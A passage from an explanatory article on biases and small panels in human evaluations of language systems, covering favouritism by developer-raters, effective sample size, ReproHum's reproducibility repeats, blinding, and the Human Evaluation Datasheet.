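The last row most resembles an AI laboratory, where a doctoral student might ask a labmate to compare two systems. Its effect is the weakest and isn't statistically significant on its own. But the students as a whole chose the interviewer's phone 49 times and the other phone 25 times, which would be unlikely by chance.

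In the second experiment, the team made one video visibly blurred and jerky. When the interviewer claimed neither phone as hers, 1 student in 50 preferred the bad video. When she said the bad one was hers, 10 in 50 did. Among drivers, the number rose from 4 in 50 to 18 in 50 with the local interviewer, and to 27 in 50 with the foreign interviewer and her translator. Most students still chose the better video, so a clear difference in quality largely overcame their wish to please. Many comparisons between AI systems involve much smaller differences.

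The participants in Bangalore were not developers, and each gave one judgement face to face, so the experiments are weak evidence of how strongly authors favour their own work. They apply more directly to labmates, employees and contractors who know which system the person asking has built. Replacing the authors with such raters doesn't remove the bias unless the new raters are blinded too. Anonymous online raters who never meet the researchers probably feel less pressure.

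In the first example in this section, raters chose the system they recognised 70% of the time. That figure may be realistic, since 72% of the men in Bangalore who preferred one of two identical videos chose the interviewer's.

### Why 200 judgements can be worth 41

Even a fair panel can be too small. Each rater has personal standards, so the fortieth judgement from someone who likes short answers adds less information than the first from someone new.

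Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ, between any two judgements by the same rater. If each rater makes m judgements, every judgement overlaps with m − 1 others, and each overlap adds ρ to the uncertainty. The judgements are then worth as much as this number of independent ones:

effective number = total judgements / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If five raters make 40 judgements each, and judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, their 200 judgements are equivalent to 200 / (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 41, independent ones. If the panel preferred the new system 60% of the time, treating all 200 judgements as independent would give a 95% interval from 53% to 67%. With 41, the interval runs from 45% to 75%, so the new system may not be ahead.

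Extra judgements from the same five people barely help, because the effective number can never exceed the number of raters divided by ρ, which here is 50:

| Raters | Judgements each | Total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 41 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 49 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. It would arise if each rater's win rate for the new system typically differed from the average by about 16 points, so that one person might choose it 66% of the time and another 34%. With a correlation of 0.02, the 200 judgements would be worth about 112 independent ones. The formula also assumes that the five raters are a random draw from the people the claim is about. If they all work in one laboratory and share tastes or favour the same system, even 41 is too high.

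Panels this small are normal in research on language systems. In *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework*, Bojic, Chen and colleagues (2023) reviewed 173 papers that had appeared at five leading conferences since 2019. The median number of evaluators was three, and the median number of items judged was 100. If each of three people judged all 100 items, their 300 judgements would be worth about 28 independent ones at the same correlation. Only 15% of the papers reported ten or more evaluators, while 62% reported between one and five. Only 16% included a statistical test of the human ratings.

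### Attempts to repeat human evaluations

The most direct way to test whether a result depends on its raters is to repeat the evaluation with different people. ReproHum, a project involving laboratories in many countries, set out to do this for published human evaluations of language systems.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, report problems that arose before the project's rating began. They found 177 candidate papers from one leading conference and one journal, then set aside those that were unsuitable or too expensive to repeat, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these could be repeated from public information. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of participant in 37.

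The team wrote to authors about all 116 papers and, even after reminders, received replies for 39%. It obtained complete information for experiments from 15 papers, or 13%. The most common reason authors gave for being unable to help was that they had left their position, usually as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Evaluations that a few developers run among themselves may be especially prone to this kind of loss, because there is no contract or payment record to consult.

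The team then chose six experiments to repeat. While working through the details, it found flaws in all but one, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. Reiter, a member of the project, called the findings so far "pretty depressing" in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* (2024), and suspected that some current methods don't give meaningful results.

ReproHum then began correcting and standardising each experiment and asking two laboratories to repeat it separately. It barred the laboratories from discussing their repeats with one another or contacting the original authors, in case this influenced the results. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report the latest eight repeats, which cover six experiments. They measure how far a system's scores vary between the original and the repeats,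 as a percentage of the average score. Variation of up to about 10% counts as good reproducibility, 10% to 30% as medium, and anything higher as poor.

| What raters judged | Raters per study | Variation | Pairs of systems in the same order as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 34 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
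| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewrite kept the meaning | 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Which paraphrase was closer in meaning | 120 in each repeat | 4 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |

The experiment on overall summary quality most resembles a typical preference study. Raters saw summaries from two systems and ranked the better one first. In the original, the new system had an average rank of 1.38 and its rival 1.57, where lower is better. The first repeat gave 1.27 and 1.33, a much smaller lead. In the second, the rival was slightly ahead, with 1.46 against 1.49. With four raters each time, a reader can't tell whether the original lead was real.

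A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, because the new panel may be the unusual one. As a check, Belz and colleagues had language models rate the definitions, and the models ranked the three systems in the same order as the original two raters.

Across all 26 experiments that the project has repeated since 2023, larger panels tended to give more repeatable results, but there were exceptions. Three experiments with only three raters had a variation below 10, while one that asked well over 100 people to count contradicted facts had a variation of 85. Experiments in which raters compared outputs averaged 16, against 23 for those in which they scored each output separately. This is encouraging for preference labels, although the tasks also differed in other ways. The original researchers had been able to supply their materials for all 26 experiments, so evaluations with lost files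 may well be less repeatable.

### Colleagues and outsiders on the same task

One of the repeats comes close to comparing insiders with outsiders. The original experiment tested systems that explain why a news claim is true or false, and its three raters were colleagues of the authors. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) gave the task to three doctoral students at their own university, who had experience of similar work. Both groups ranked three explanations of each claim, in shuffled order, by how well they covered the important points. One explanation came from human fact-checkers, one from a model trained only to explain, and one from a model trained to explain and judge the claim at the same time, the approach the original authors favoured.

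Average ranks for the same 40 claims were as follows, where lower is better:

| Explanation | Authors' colleagues | Outside students |
|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checkers | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| Model with joint training | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| Model trained only to explain | 1.88 | 2.03 |

The colleagues and the outsiders ranked the models in the same order. The colleagues put the authors' favoured model 0.19 ranks ahead of the simpler one, and the outsiders put it 0.20 ahead, so there is no sign that the colleagues were biased towards it.

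This is only one experiment, with three people on each side, all experienced in fact-checking tasks. The colleagues were not authors, and shuffling may have kept them from knowing which model was which. The result still shows that people close to a project can reach the same verdict as people outside it.

### In defence of insiders

Supporters of using developers as raters can point out that many other raters receive little preparation. In 2023, Belz and colleagues examined 28 experiments in detail and found that none gave raters an explicit training session and only one gave them a practice round. Developers may also take more care than contractors who want to finish quickly.

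Careful raters can detect an improvement with fewer comparisons. Suppose a new system gives the better answer in 60% of pairs (again, the numbers are invented). Blinded developers who spot the better answer 90% of the time would report a win rate of 58%, while hurried contractors who spot it 70% of the time would report 54%. The developers would need about 150 comparisons to distinguish their result from chance, and the contractors about 600. A team that wants to detect a real improvement may therefore reasonably prefer careful, blinded insiders to careless outsiders.

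The argument is much weaker without blinding. Random carelessness pulls a win rate towards 50%, so it can hide a real lead but will create a false one only by chance. Developers who recognise their own system's outputs can create a false lead by favouring them, as the 56% example shows. Contractors can also create one if they all take the same shortcut, as when the raters hired by Ziegler and colleagues rewarded copied sentences. But a researcher can catch that by reading some of the outputs, whereas developers may not notice that they are favouring their own system.

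### Blinding, and checking that it worked

Blinding is the easiest remedy for favouritism. Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe blinding assessors as a minor task compared with running a trial, and say it is possible in nearly all trials, though it sometimes takes ingenuity. In one study they cite, researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures so that surgeons couldn't see which implant a patient had received.

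For text, hiding the systems' names, as Taori and colleagues did when they evaluated Alpaca, is not enough. Someone who isn't rating should also shuffle the outputs and remove giveaways such as a stock opening phrase. But users may care about the features that identify a system. If one chatbot's main advantage is its clear layout, removing the layout changes what the test measures.

A team can check whether blinding worked by asking raters, after each choice, to guess which output came from their own system. Accuracy near 50% suggests that it did. If raters are right 65% of the time, and they guess at random whenever they don't recognise their system, then they recognise it in about 30% of pairs (2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30). If accuracy is well above 50%, the team should give the comparison to people who don't know the system.

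Blinding can't remove a shared taste, such as a liking for terse answers.

### Outside checks and rater identifiers

Some medical researchers have unblinded assessors assess every patient and then have blinded assessors check a small sample. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against this because the sample is usually too small to reveal the bias. An AI evaluation has the same problem if outsiders repeat only 50 of the authors' judgements. If the two groups disagree on a fifth of those pairs, the difference between their win rates has a standard error of about six points, as large as the bias in the first example. With 500 pairs, the standard error falls to about two points.

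When both developers and outsiders have rated a system, the researchers can publish the result with and without the developers' labels. To do this, they need to record who gave each label. If they also release the labels with anonymous identifiers, as Kirk and colleagues recommended, other people can repeat the calculation and estimate the correlation within raters instead of assuming a figure such as 0.1. But in a small laboratory, an identifier such as "doctoral student, rater 3" may reveal who someone is, so it is safer to record only whether each rater worked on the system.

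Removing developers' labels works only if enough outsiders remain. Suppose three developers and two outsiders each judge 40 pairs. If the developers choose the new system 65% of the time and the outsiders 50%, the combined win rate is 59%, and it falls to 50% without the developers. But if judgements by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the outsiders' 80 judgements are worth only about 16 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 25% to 75%. The researchers would know that the 59% depends on the developers' labels, but not whether outsiders prefer the new system. They would have to recruit enough outsiders from the beginning to find that out.

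### The Human Evaluation Datasheet

ReproHum uses a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, to record how researchers ran an evaluation. The form includes the number of evaluators, the answers they could give, the quality they judged, and whether they compared outputs or scored them one at a time. Laboratories complete it before repeating an experiment. In 2023, Belz and colleagues recommended that researchers accept the extra work of keeping such records for their own evaluations.

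For a study with developer-raters, a completed form is most useful if it also records which raters helped build the system, whether they knew which outputs came from it, and how many labels they supplied. Those details let a reader judge how much favouritism could have affected the result. They don't make the result sounder, because an evaluation by three authors can be fully documented and still biased.

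The form is useful even to a team that never expects anyone to repeat its work. If the team fills it in before collecting ratings and stores it with the labels, the team still has a record after the student who ran the evaluation leaves.
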